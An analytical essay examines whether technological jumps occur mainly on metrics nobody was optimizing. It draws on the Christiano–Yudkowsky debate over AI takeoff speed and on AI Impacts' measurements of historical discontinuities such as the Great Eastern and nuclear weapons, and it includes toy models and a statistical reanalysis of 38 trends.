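# Do technological discontinuities occur mainly on metrics nobody was optimizing?

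## What the argument claims and how a jump is measured

In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Its owners never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

Some researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence see a general pattern in cases like this one. Ship size jumped, but the vessel failed on the measure shipowners were paying for, which was income from passengers and cargo. These researchers propose that technologies improve gradually on the metrics people spend money to improve, and that sudden jumps appear mainly on metrics nobody was working on. A metric here is any quantity that tracks how good a technology is, such as the tonnage of ships, the cost of a unit of output or a program's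 score on a benchmark. An optimized metric is one that people were already spending money and effort to improve before the jump. A neglected metric is one that few people were trying to improve, or that changed only as a by-product of other aims.

The claim matters for AI because companies are trying hard to make AI useful. If optimized metrics rise smoothly, and usefulness is an optimized metric, then steadily more useful systems should appear before one that transforms the world. If either premise fails, a system could be far more capable than anything that came shortly before it.

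### The dispute over takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to transforming it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated its likely speed in 2008, with Hanson expecting gradual change and Yudkowsky expecting sudden change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then took over the gradualist side, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The claim about optimized metrics comes from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which restated and extended the gradualist case.

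Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a passage that appears in the forum thread *Heretical thoughts on AI*, he also requires an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one. He says there that he used output because he thought it was a good barometer for the other effects of powerful AI, including large military advantages.

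Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would involve much faster growth than today's. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A world economy growing at 19% a year would be unlike any in living memory, yet it would meet Christiano's definition if it doubled over four years before it first doubled in a single year. His opponents expect no such four-year doubling beforehand. In his commentary on the essay, which opens the online transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky described his main expectation as growth of around 5% a year until an AI system kills everyone. He accepted that the test divided the two views and said he would gladly argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

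The test applies a more general idea, continuous takeoff, in which slightly weaker systems with nearly as much effect precede each very powerful one. Yudkowsky objected that some precursor of this kind nearly always exists if one looks closely enough. For example, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago was almost self-sustaining before it became the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, but that was only an hour earlier, and it gave no useful power. He also denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. Both objections are stronger against a loose statement of continuity than against the output test, which requires years of visible economic change and so excludes a precursor that nobody outside the laboratory would notice.

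### Christiano's statement of the claim

Christiano introduced the claim about metrics while answering an argument from evolution. Advocates of fast takeoff note that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees, though the two species separated recently on an evolutionary timescale, and infer that intelligence can increase abruptly. Christiano replied that natural selection was not optimizing for general usefulness. He wrote that evolution changes continuously on the narrow metric it optimizes but can change extremely fast on others. He thought the same was true of engineering, where "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". He expected AI developers to optimize for usefulness, so he expected "progress in usefulness" to be much closer to linear.

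"Linear" is used loosely here to mean without sudden breaks, rather than with a constant yearly gain. Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano said he expected continuously accelerating, hyperbolic growth, which follows a curve that steepens toward infinity at a finite date.

The passage draws an analogy between a generalization about technology and a forecast about AI developers. The generalization is that unoptimized features jump and optimized ones do not. The forecast is that developers will aim at the quality that turns out to matter. Christiano named no historical cases in the passage, and Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that the whole essay treated smooth progress as the default without discussing particular technologies that had progressed smoothly. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the generalization is true. To test that, researchers need a definition of a jump that they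 can apply to ships, explosives and computer programs alike.

### Measuring a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, worked out a definition of discontinuity after collecting around ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. A discontinuity is a jump far above the extrapolated past trend, and its size is the number of additional years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

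The researchers take the last known value of the metric and the average yearly gain up to that point, and compare them with the new value. Suppose that the last reading was 600 units, five years ago, and that the metric had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have in fact passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

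size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (past gain per year) − (years since last value)

If the past trend is exponential, meaning that it grows by a steady percentage, the jump is measured instead as the number of years of compound growth needed to get from the old value to the new one. AI Impacts reports discontinuities of ten years or more and calls those of at least a hundred years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the new value clearly breaks an established trend. This judgment is needed because a hundred-year jump in sparse or erratic data may only reflect the lack of a reliable trend to measure it against.

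A sudden advance does not count as a discontinuity if it only brings a metric back to its old trend. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes the whole century's expected gain in a day, the formula gives zero, because the new value is exactly on the old trend.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the shape of the trend. AI Impacts normally assumes a linear or exponential trend and does not search for curves that fit better. Its *Historic trends in ship size* uses the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in for large ships in general. The *Great Eastern* is a 416-year discontinuity in tonnage if the trend is exponential. A hyperbola fits the naval data better, and the ship is only 11 years ahead of that curve. But no ship of that date, however big, could have been further ahead, because the hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size about 11 years later.

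Because the formula divides by the past rate of progress, a given gain looks bigger on a metric that was barely moving. If the metric in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the leap from 600 to 800 would be ten years of progress in five. That is a gap of five years, which AI Impacts would not report. If effort speeds up ordinary progress, as one would expect, an optimized metric needs a much larger leap than a neglected one to count as discontinuous. This arithmetic alone could explain some of the contrast between optimized and neglected metrics. The measure is still the right one for a forecaster, who wants to know how far events can outrun a trend, but it does not show that effort makes the leaps themselves smaller.

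Someone also has to choose which metrics to examine. A new cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, might change the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the number of injuries, the price of cotton and many other quantities, but it need not produce a jump in all of them. AI Impacts excluded quantities very far from anyone's concern, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because it expected them to show many uninteresting discontinuities. Few people would dispute the claim for such quantities, so the useful comparison is between quantities that people pay to raise and those they care about somewhat but do not pursue.

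### Jumps, changes of pace and fast growth

A metric's growth can become ten times faster without producing a reportable discontinuity. Suppose the metric in the earlier example, which stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 units a year, starts gaining 20. With yearly readings, the first new value is 620. That is ten years of progress at the old rate in one year, so the metric is nine years ahead of trend, just under the threshold. The following year's jump is about the same size. AI Impacts generally recognizes a new, faster growth mode at the third point, and after that 20 units a year is the trend.

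Now suppose that the only new reading comes after five years. It is 700 units, which is 50 years of progress in five, so the method gives a 45-year discontinuity. The technology is the same in both versions and only the spacing of the data differs, so a jump in an old and thinly documented record is weaker evidence of a sudden event than the same jump in a yearly series. For example, Grace found vast changes in the land speed record's rate of progress, but by AI Impacts' usual method no single record was far enough above the trend to count as a robust discontinuity.

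Growth can also be very fast without a jump or a change of pace. A quantity that doubles every year for twenty years grows about a millionfold, and an exponential trend fitted to its early years would have predicted all of that growth. The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled an AI takeoff roughly like this. In his model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay about the model, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is far too steep to ski.

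Christiano's test and AI Impacts' measure are compatible once these two cases are distinguished. If world output had been growing by 3% a year and then doubled within the next year, that year would bring about 23 years of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of about 22 years. If growth instead rose first to 19% and stayed there for four years, the first of those years would bring about six years of progress at the old rate, and a discontinuity of five years is too small to report. Output would then be doubling every four years, so a later doubling in a single year would be a discontinuity of only three years. The slow path reaches the same growth rate as the fast one without a reportable discontinuity. A person can therefore accept everything Christiano says about optimized metrics and still expect AI to remake the economy within a decade. Smooth progress gives warning through earlier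 and weaker versions of what is coming, but the warning may be short.

### Three readings of the claim

The statement that discontinuities occur mainly on metrics nobody was optimizing can mean three different things:

- (a) Jumps are rarer on optimized metrics than on neglected ones.
- (b) Jumps are rarer on optimized metrics only while the effort behind those metrics is steady.
- (c) The AI metrics that matter will be optimized before they matter.

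Christiano drew part of this distinction in 2021. He told Yudkowsky that his view predicted that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them, which is the idea behind reading (a). He called reading (c), that people would spend enormous sums on all of the relevant technologies, "a separate prediction".

Reading (a) is a claim about history, and in principle a researcher could test it by sorting past metrics into optimized and non-optimized groups and counting the jumps in each. In 2020 Grace still listed the question among those that AI Impacts might answer in future. Even if jumps proved ten times rarer on optimized metrics, the forecast about AI would not follow, because a low rate of jumps across many technologies is compatible with a jump in AI. A forecaster would also have to show that the ability that triggers takeoff belongs in the optimized group, and that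 the conditions that kept past metrics smooth will hold for it.

Reading (b) is about one of those conditions. Suppose that raising the earlier metric, which stands at 600, costs a million dollars for every 2 units, and that the whole field spends a million a year. A large company then spends 100 million over five years. If each million still buys 2 units, the metric reaches 800, and AI Impacts' formula gives the same 95-year discontinuity as before. Progress is even when plotted against money spent, but jumps when plotted against time. The metric was being optimized throughout, since people were paying to raise it from the start.

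Christiano used this distinction to explain AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. He said such a jump happens when a large laboratory replaces individual programmers as the source of the leading programs, and he put its size at only a few years. He thought the way to predict it was to ask how playing strength depends on research and development spending. He said his view of AI as a whole would move closer to Yudkowsky's if investment rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

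"Steady" in reading (b) therefore cannot mean constant. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected that to eventually reach something like trillions. Even one trillion would be a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. That increase could produce a fast but even climb if it were spread over a decade or more, but if it happened in a year or two, it could produce a jump on metrics that many people were already trying to raise. Because spending on AI is changing, the forecast of continuous takeoff depends on reading (b) and on the further assumption that spending will not jump suddenly at the critical time.

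Yudkowsky attacked reading (c) the hardest. He argued that important technologies often begin as odd prototypes inside large fields, because the crucial investment lay outside the part of the field that everyone was competing over. People spent a great deal on travelling machines before the Wright brothers flew, and on weapons before the atomic bomb, but hardly any of that money went into the designs that worked. He concluded that advances very often come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". On his account, even with trillions of dollars flowing into AI, one group could spend a billion on the path that matters before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it.

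These examples fit reading (a), because in each one a thinly funded line of work leapt ahead. But they undermine the inference from "the field is well funded" to "the metric that matters is optimized". Even many more such examples would leave the forecast about AI undecided, because each would also show that investors had been focusing on other work.

Christiano answered that AI has few such corners. He said the decisive technology should at least include using AI to automate AI research, and he thought it unlikely that a component could help with general problem solving but with none of the tasks for which people already use machine learning. He argued that if a world-ending system could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should be coming out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky allowed that AI might develop this way and cited semiconductor manufacturing, where huge investments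 buy many small improvements, as a precedent. But he considered the precedent narrow and asked how anyone could tell in advance that AI would follow it. They spent much of the conversation looking for a bet that would distinguish their views before takeoff, but didn't agree on terms.

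## Why sustained effort should make progress smooth

More money should make a technology improve faster, but it wouldn't necessarily make progress smoother, because a well-funded field could have more jumps than a poorly funded one. Gradualists give three reasons to expect smoother progress. People make improvements as they become possible, so no backlog builds up. The many contributions in a busy field average out. And buyers will pay for an inferior version of a product, so somebody builds one before the good version.

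### Taking improvements as they appear

At any time, there is a gap between the level a metric could reach with known methods and the highest level anyone has bothered to reach. A toy model shows how this unused improvement can produce a jump.

Suppose general advances in tools and materials raise the feasible level of some metric by 5% a year. If engineers try to reach that level every year, the metric rises in steps of 5%. If nobody tries for 40 years, the first serious attempt raises it about sevenfold (1.05^40 ≈ 7), even though the feasible level grew just as steadily.

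A neglected metric often drifts upward a little as a by-product of other work. If this one drifts by 1% a year, it has reached about 1.5 times its starting level when the serious attempt takes it to 7. On AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of about 156 years, well over the threshold for a large one, while the yearly attempts produce no discontinuity.

Effort doesn't have to be constant for progress to count as smooth. If engineers return to the metric every ten years, it rises in steps of 63%, but AI Impacts' formula gives each step a size of zero because the step adds ten years of progress after ten years. In this model, a reportable jump requires a change in how much attention the metric gets.

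AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Some people expect a jump because adding hardware might bring outsized gains. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of performance, so a jump would require the opportunity itself to appear suddenly.

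Christiano applies the same reasoning to what he calls universality, a system's ability to keep learning on its own until it reaches any level of capability. If universality is very useful, designers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. In their exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano), Yudkowsky called this very plausible but said it left out what happens next. Once a weak universal system looks exciting, its owners may give it a hundred times more computing power, and the argument doesn't guarantee that years will pass before it becomes dangerous.

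The toy model also depends on the feasible level rising gradually. Sustained effort prevents a backlog of unused improvements, but it doesn't make a large discovery any smaller. Suppose a discovery doubles the feasible level in a single year, on top of the usual 5% growth. If engineers have tried to improve the metric every year, it will slightly more than double, which is a discontinuity of about 14 years. If they had ignored it for the previous 40 years, it would rise about fourteenfold.

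The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* goes further and argues that optimizing a metric directly makes sudden change in it more likely. Evolution and steepest descent, a method that repeatedly steps in the direction that improves the score fastest, both follow the directions of greatest change, so they should go over more "cliffs" than a random search. This is a sensible point about how quickly a search finds a cliff. But the same search also speeds up ordinary progress, so a cliff of a given height equals fewer years of that progress. Whether optimized metrics show more or fewer jumps then depends on how common cliffs are compared with backlogs, which we can't determine by reasoning about search methods.

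### Averaging many contributions

Suppose that a year's progress on a metric is the sum of n independent improvements of similar size. The average total grows in proportion to n, but the typical deviation from it grows only as √n, so relative fluctuation falls as 1/√n. If the standard deviation of a single improvement is as large as its average size, a year's progress typically varies by about 50% with four improvements, 10% with a hundred and 1% with ten thousand.

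Independence between improvements is a strong assumption, because a faster computer chip can improve every program in a field at once, and some improvements don't help until others are in place. A commenter on one of Robin Hanson's posts gave the first nuclear bomb as an example of the latter. Many small advances each added nothing to the maximum explosive yield, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

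Similar size is an even stronger assumption. In many fields a few contributions are far bigger than the rest, and mathematicians often describe such cases with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a step larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The lower the exponent α, the more common very large steps are. The effect on averaging depends on its value:

- If α is above 2, the 1/√n rule holds.
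- If α is between 1 and 2, relative fluctuation falls more slowly, as n^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.5, a hundred times as many improvements cut it by a factor of about 5 instead of 10.
- If α is below 1, the largest step keeps, on average, about the same share of the total however many steps there are. With α = 0.5, the whole total averages only about twice its largest step.

These exponents affect how often discontinuities occur. If α = 1.5, the chance that a single improvement this year will be worth ten average years of progress is about 0.6% in a field with one improvement a year, 0.06% with a hundred, and 0.006% with ten thousand. A hundredfold increase in activity therefore makes such jumps ten times rarer, even though the tail is fairly heavy. If α is below 1, the chance of a step ten times as large as a typical year's progress stays about the same however many people join the field.

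The averaging argument depends on how unequal innovations are. Hanson calls this lumpiness, and the wiki page *Lumpiness* quotes a definition in which innovations are lumpy if their "gain relative to effort varies over a wide range". In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson argues that a large literature finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, though nuclear weapons and the origin of humans may be exceptions. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks a few bigger innovations occasionally come along.

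Hanson proposed using citations to check whether progress in AI is unusually lumpy. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so in a field with lumpier progress, citations should be spread more unequally among papers. He cited a paper in *Science* which found that, in most disciplines, the citation counts of papers from the same year have the same distribution once divided by the discipline's average. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.

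This evidence is indirect, as Hanson partly acknowledged. Citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on how large it is, in which case every field would have the same curve however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. Even if citations do reflect size, a curve shared by all fields shows only that AI is not unusually lumpy, not that any field is smooth. The *Science* paper fitted the counts with a lognormal distribution, which is skewed but has a finite variance, so averaging over enough contributions would eventually make progress smooth, though it may take a very large number of them.

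Hanson also argued that one big gain, such as AlphaGo Zero's at Go, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the overall distribution of gains, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change estimates of earthquakes in general. Two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. He is right that a single big gain is weak evidence if everyone already expects occasional large ones. But earthquakes are an awkward comparison for someone defending smoothness, because a few of the largest release most of the seismic energy.

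In a forum thread about the 2021 discussions, a commenter who appears from the exchange to be Christiano guessed that big jumps supply about 10% of progress on problems people care about, and relatively smooth improvement supplies the other 90%. He was measuring progress on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. If a technology improves a thousandfold, jumps contribute a factor of about 2 and smooth improvement a factor of about 500. At 5% a year, one doubling is 14 years of progress, so his estimate allows a reportable discontinuity every century or so.

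The commenter expected the share to be lower for problems that people care about more. His figure is an informed guess, and it is hard to check because he let the size of a "relatively smooth" step depend on how many people were working on the problem.

### Paying for worse versions

Ideas can arrive suddenly even when performance doesn't, because turning an idea into something useful takes work and the first attempt is usually poor. Christiano's basic case for gradual progress, in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), builds on this. He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as big an impact. He thinks this kind of argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

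Developers have an incentive to build a worse version first because it can earn money. Suppose someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, because its owner would have six months of enormous profits. Existing products also limit how much a new one changes. In AI Impacts' example, a new audio player can spread quickly to many computers but only replaces a slightly inferior one on each.

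This mechanism works only if the worse version is noticeably easier to build and useful enough to sell, and if there is time to sell it before the better version arrives. Yudkowsky mainly disputed the usefulness of early versions. He claimed that a nearly complete precursor can have almost no effect, and asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He also asked which earlier paper had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and led, a year before Bitcoin, to a currency with a tenth of its transactions.

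Christiano replied that his claim was about what earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about precursors with 90% of the technology. If some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, he expected that a system built years earlier could have done the same in a month, and that the earlier system would have taken off instead. An unfinished design with nearly all the right ideas therefore doesn't contradict his view, but a product would if it did something valuable when nothing before it could do even a slower or more expensive version.

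By that standard, neither of Yudkowsky's business examples is very strong. A company with most of Amazon's ideas might serve customers almost as well and still be worth very little, because a market leader can turn a small advantage into most of the profit. Bitcoin started a new metric, the number of cryptocurrency transactions, but every new metric starts at zero. AI Impacts treats these starts separately for that reason, noting that even the number of scooters of a particular brand once went from zero to one. People could already make electronic payments, and Yudkowsky mentioned e-gold as a predecessor. Still, the Amazon example is a warning that a small lead in ability can bring a very large lead in wealth or influence, even if the best available service improves smoothly.

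Yudkowsky had a better argument, that people might not be allowed to buy the worse version. He said that regulation blocks improvements that take only a little cleverness, so the economy rewards only those large enough to get around the obstacles. A currency 10% better than e-gold would still have been illegal, so someone had to invent Bitcoin. He thought AI would run into similar barriers in aviation, medicine and housing. Christiano answered that there was plenty of room in factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and that every jurisdiction was unlikely to refuse to build.

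He did concede that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. As with the backlog in the toy model, the feasible level rises while the level in use stays the same, and then the gap closes all at once.

Secrecy can have a similar effect even in a competitive field. Suppose the best existing method improves by 5% a year, and a new method starts out ten times worse but improves by 50% a year. The new method catches up after about six and a half years. If its developers publish their results annually, each year from then on brings about eight years of progress at the old rate, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If they keep the method private for three years after it catches up, the first public result is almost three times better than the old method,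 a discontinuity of about 22 years. Christiano expected new competitors to appear while they were still slightly worse than the leaders, which would warn outsiders. Yudkowsky expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale.

### Deciding what counts as a field

These mechanisms all support Christiano's prediction that progress is easier where people have spent little money. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts to work only after its builders hear about a particular training technique. Christiano said this would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the best systems in the world, because the leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit".

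A commenter on the published conversations objected that the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. The Wright brothers' field was uncrowded if it was heavier-than-air flight, more crowded if it included balloons and airships, and very crowded if it was transport as a whole. After any jump, a gradualist can define the field narrowly enough to say that it was neglected. If AGI arrives suddenly through some new technique, he can say that few people were working on that technique, even though many were working on AI.

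Christiano sometimes draws the boundary narrowly. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a follow-up discussion that included Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, he said that investment in "Better Software" in general gave no reason to think that progress at Go would be hard. This looks convenient to someone who suspects him of choosing the boundary afterwards.

One way to meet the objection is to name the metric first, then count the people who worked on raising it and the money spent on it, whatever the method, over, say, the ten years before the jump. By this rule, Christiano's treatment of Go is legitimate, because most people who were paying for better software were not paying for stronger Go programs, so their money doesn't belong in the count.

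The same rule applies clearly to the Wright brothers. Few people were spending money to increase how far a powered aeroplane could carry a pilot, and that distance jumped from zero. The first aeroplane did not lower the cost of travel between cities, which many people were spending money to reduce. Both results fit the claim about optimized metrics, whether or not aviation counted as part of transport.

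Counting effort by metric rather than by method can also produce evidence against the claim. Armies had long paid for more powerful explosives, so the atomic bomb was a jump on an optimized metric, however little of that money had gone into fission. Counting by method would let a gradualist excuse the bomb as the product of a neglected field, but Christiano treats nuclear weapons as an exception.

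Counting by method has a worse fault for forecasting, which is that every future breakthrough comes from an uncrowded field by definition, since nobody has spent anything on a technique that does not yet exist. Only a metric can be classed as crowded or uncrowded in advance. Broad metrics may be enough for this purpose. AI Impacts argues that if AGI suddenly had some new trait that could revolutionize the economy, it would also produce a jump in things that people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The researchers acknowledge that they may not have looked properly at very broad metrics in their search for past discontinuities.

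Companies rarely record how much of their research budget goes toward each quality of a product, and a researcher who already knows where the jumps were may be tempted to call those metrics neglected. Ideally, whoever sorts the metrics by spending would not know how they later moved. The count should also include failed projects, because a list of only successes would make large returns look normal. Christiano said he would be surprised if a given amount of research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, but not if it produced ten times its cost in a case selected for having worked well.

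Broad metrics tend to move more smoothly than narrow ones, regardless of effort. If an index tracks the average quality of 100 equally important products and one of them improves sevenfold overnight, the index rises by only 6%. Broad metrics, such as the cost of transport, also attract the most money. A study that compared them with narrow, neglected ones would therefore find fewer jumps among the optimized metrics even if effort had no smoothing effect. To isolate the effect of effort, a researcher would have to compare metrics of similar breadth that received very different amounts of money.

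## What a survey of 38 historical trends shows

Most of the historical data in this debate come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020. The researchers sorted metrics by how close each one comes to the purpose of the activity, not by the effort behind it, so their data can't test the claim directly. They found far more jumps on metrics further from that purpose. This pattern is weaker than the raw counts suggest, so it supports the gradualists less than it first appears to.

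### How AI Impacts chose the trends

The researchers looked for discontinuities by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offering a bounty on their website. Discover magazine reported payments of $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers then looked for data on metrics related to each suggestion and dropped many suggestions for which they found none. AI Impacts warns that the resulting set is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities and offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

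The final set has 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one large discontinuity, of a hundred years or more. The trends had 88 discontinuities in total, 39 of them large. Many of the 88 were in noisy or patchy data, and only 20 were robust, 14 of them large.

Ten events account for those 14, because a single event can cause jumps in several trends. They are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the first nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic that superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) at over 90 kelvin, compared with about 30 kelvin for the previous best materials.

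On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. The forum commenter who appears to be Christiano had guessed about 10% for problems people care about. The two figures are hard to compare because AI Impacts picked its trends for their jumps, and most of them track qualities that are not the main point of the activity. Both should raise its figure, but it counted only clear jumps equal to a century or more of progress, which lowers it.

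Picking cases for their jumps makes discontinuities look too common overall. The comparison between types of metric would still be fair if people noticed jumps equally well in every type, but Grace points out that they may not. A record-breaking ship or tower draws public attention, so somebody will suggest it to a researcher decades later. A sudden fall in the cost of carrying freight might appear only in company accounts.

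### Features and performance

AI Impacts calls a metric a feature if it measures something good that is not close to the whole purpose of the activity, such as the size of a ship or the brightness of a lamp. A performance proxy roughly measures the purpose itself, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. A value proxy roughly measures net value once costs are included, such as the real price of books. The researchers also separated metrics about usable products from technical metrics about physical quantities, and from metrics about whole industries or societies. This is how AI Impacts' counts divide:

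| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Average per trend | Trends with any | Large discontinuities | Trends with a large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 | 32 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Product features had about 14 times as many discontinuities per trend as product performance proxies. That ratio is a poor guide because many of the jumps come from a few long, erratic series. AI Impacts tracked structure heights from before the pyramids, but image recognition for only three years. Counting the trends of each type that had at least one jump is a safer comparison.

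Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the type of metric made no difference. Of the 22 trends in the two product groups, 11 had a large discontinuity and 11 did not. Six trends can be chosen from 22 in 74,613 ways, and in 462 of those all six lack a large discontinuity. The probability is therefore 0.6%, or 1.2% if equally uneven splits in the other direction count too. For discontinuities of any size, which occurred in 13 of the 16 trends in one group and 2 of the 6 in the other, the probability is about 5%.

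These figures overstate the evidence because the test treats every trend as independent. Matching the case studies to the totals in the table suggests that the 11 product features with large jumps are three speeds for crossing the Atlantic (for passengers, messages and military payloads), four versions of the record for tallest structure, two measures of ship size, the longest bridge span, and the greatest altitude reached by a man-made object. Columbus's second voyage counts as a large discontinuity in all three Atlantic trends because a ship carries all three kinds of cargo at the same speed. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for its tonnage and its weight.

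Merging the 11 trends into those five subjects, while keeping every other trend separate, changes the comparison to 5 of 10 against 0 of 6 and raises the probability from 1.2% to about 9%. Merging related trends among the rest could raise or lower that probability.

The zero for performance proxies also depends on how two early cotton gins are treated. AI Impacts gives cotton cleaned per person per day as an example of a performance proxy, and on that metric the gins, dated 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years. The researchers suspected gaps in the record and evidently left both out of the count. That was reasonable, but they kept large jumps in some other sparse series, such as book production, which they sampled only every 50 or 100 years from AD 600. If cotton cleaning counts as a trend with a large discontinuity, the probability for the original comparison rises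 from 1.2% to about 6%. If the related trends are also merged, it rises to about 31%, so the result could easily be due to chance.

Technical features also pose a problem for the gradualist reading. The temperature at which a material superconducts is no closer to the purpose of most related work than the height of a tower is. If distance from the purpose determined how often metrics jump, technical features should jump about as often as product features. But technical features averaged one discontinuity per trend, while product features averaged 4.6. Large jumps occurred in 3 of 8 technical features and 0 of 6 performance proxies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

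Grace found more than five discontinuities per trend among metrics of object size, compared with an average of about two across all trends. One possible explanation is that a single rich or stubborn builder can decide to make an object much bigger, but nobody can find a better superconductor just by deciding to. If so, the high count for product features reflects the building of monuments and big machines as much as neglect of those metrics.

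Value proxies are the closest of the three classes to what buyers pay for, and none had a discontinuity. But there were only three. Just over half of all the trends in the study had a discontinuity, and at that rate a group of three would have none about one time in nine. Grace adds that value proxies were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers were more likely to miss a discontinuity. The price of books, for example, seems to have fallen sharply after the printing press was invented. But it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, reportedly because paper replaced parchment, and the data are too uncertain to show whether the second fall broke the trend.

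### Features that attracted effort

A feature is not necessarily a neglected metric. AI Impacts classes ship size as a feature, but navies had good reasons to build larger ships. It explains that in the age of sail, fleets fought in long lines, and a larger ship carried more guns and was harder to sink. Assuming a linear or exponential trend, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships still had 11 discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years from 1637 to 1876.

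Atlantic crossing speed also seems to be in the product-feature group, but shipping lines competed for it openly. Grace notes that passenger liners had been getting steadily faster for about 80 years before the first non-stop flight, and that the fastest held a title, the Blue Riband. Sorting the trends by effort would move passenger speed, and probably warship size, into the optimized group, along with their jumps.

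Performance proxies can also be neglected if few people are working on the activity. In the sparse records of cotton cleaning, output per worker grew by about 0.05% a year before 1747 and about 4% a year afterwards, although the metric was equally close to the purpose of the work in both periods.

AI Impacts' classes are therefore only a rough proxy for the distinction in the gradualist claim. Grace kept the finding about features separate from the question of effort, which she left open.

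### How the yardstick favours slow metrics

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, so a fourfold jump counts as two years on a metric that doubles every year and about 139 years on one that grows by 1% a year. The table shows how the thresholds change with the earlier growth rate, assuming the last reading was a year before the jump.

| Earlier growth per year | Years of progress in a fourfold jump | Increase needed for a ten-year discontinuity | Increase needed for a hundred-year discontinuity |
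|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 139 | 12% | 2.7 times |
| 5% | 28 | 71% | about 140 times |
| 20% | 7.6 | 7.4 times | about 100 million times |
| 100% | 2 | about 2,000 times | more than 10^30 times |

A large discontinuity is practically impossible on a metric that doubles every year. The first nuclear weapons released over 2,000 times as much energy per unit of weight as earlier explosives, but even that increase would equal only about 11 years of progress on such a metric. AI Impacts measured it as a jump of about 7,000 years because explosives had been improving slowly.

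The study's data on artificial light show the effect within a single trend. Grace reports that maximum intensity grew by about half a percent a year before 1943, when argon flashes (very bright explosive light sources) produced a discontinuity of roughly a thousand years. At that rate, a thousand years of progress is an increase of about 150 times. Over the next 65 years, intensity grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. At that pace, another 150-fold increase would have been less than eight years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to report.

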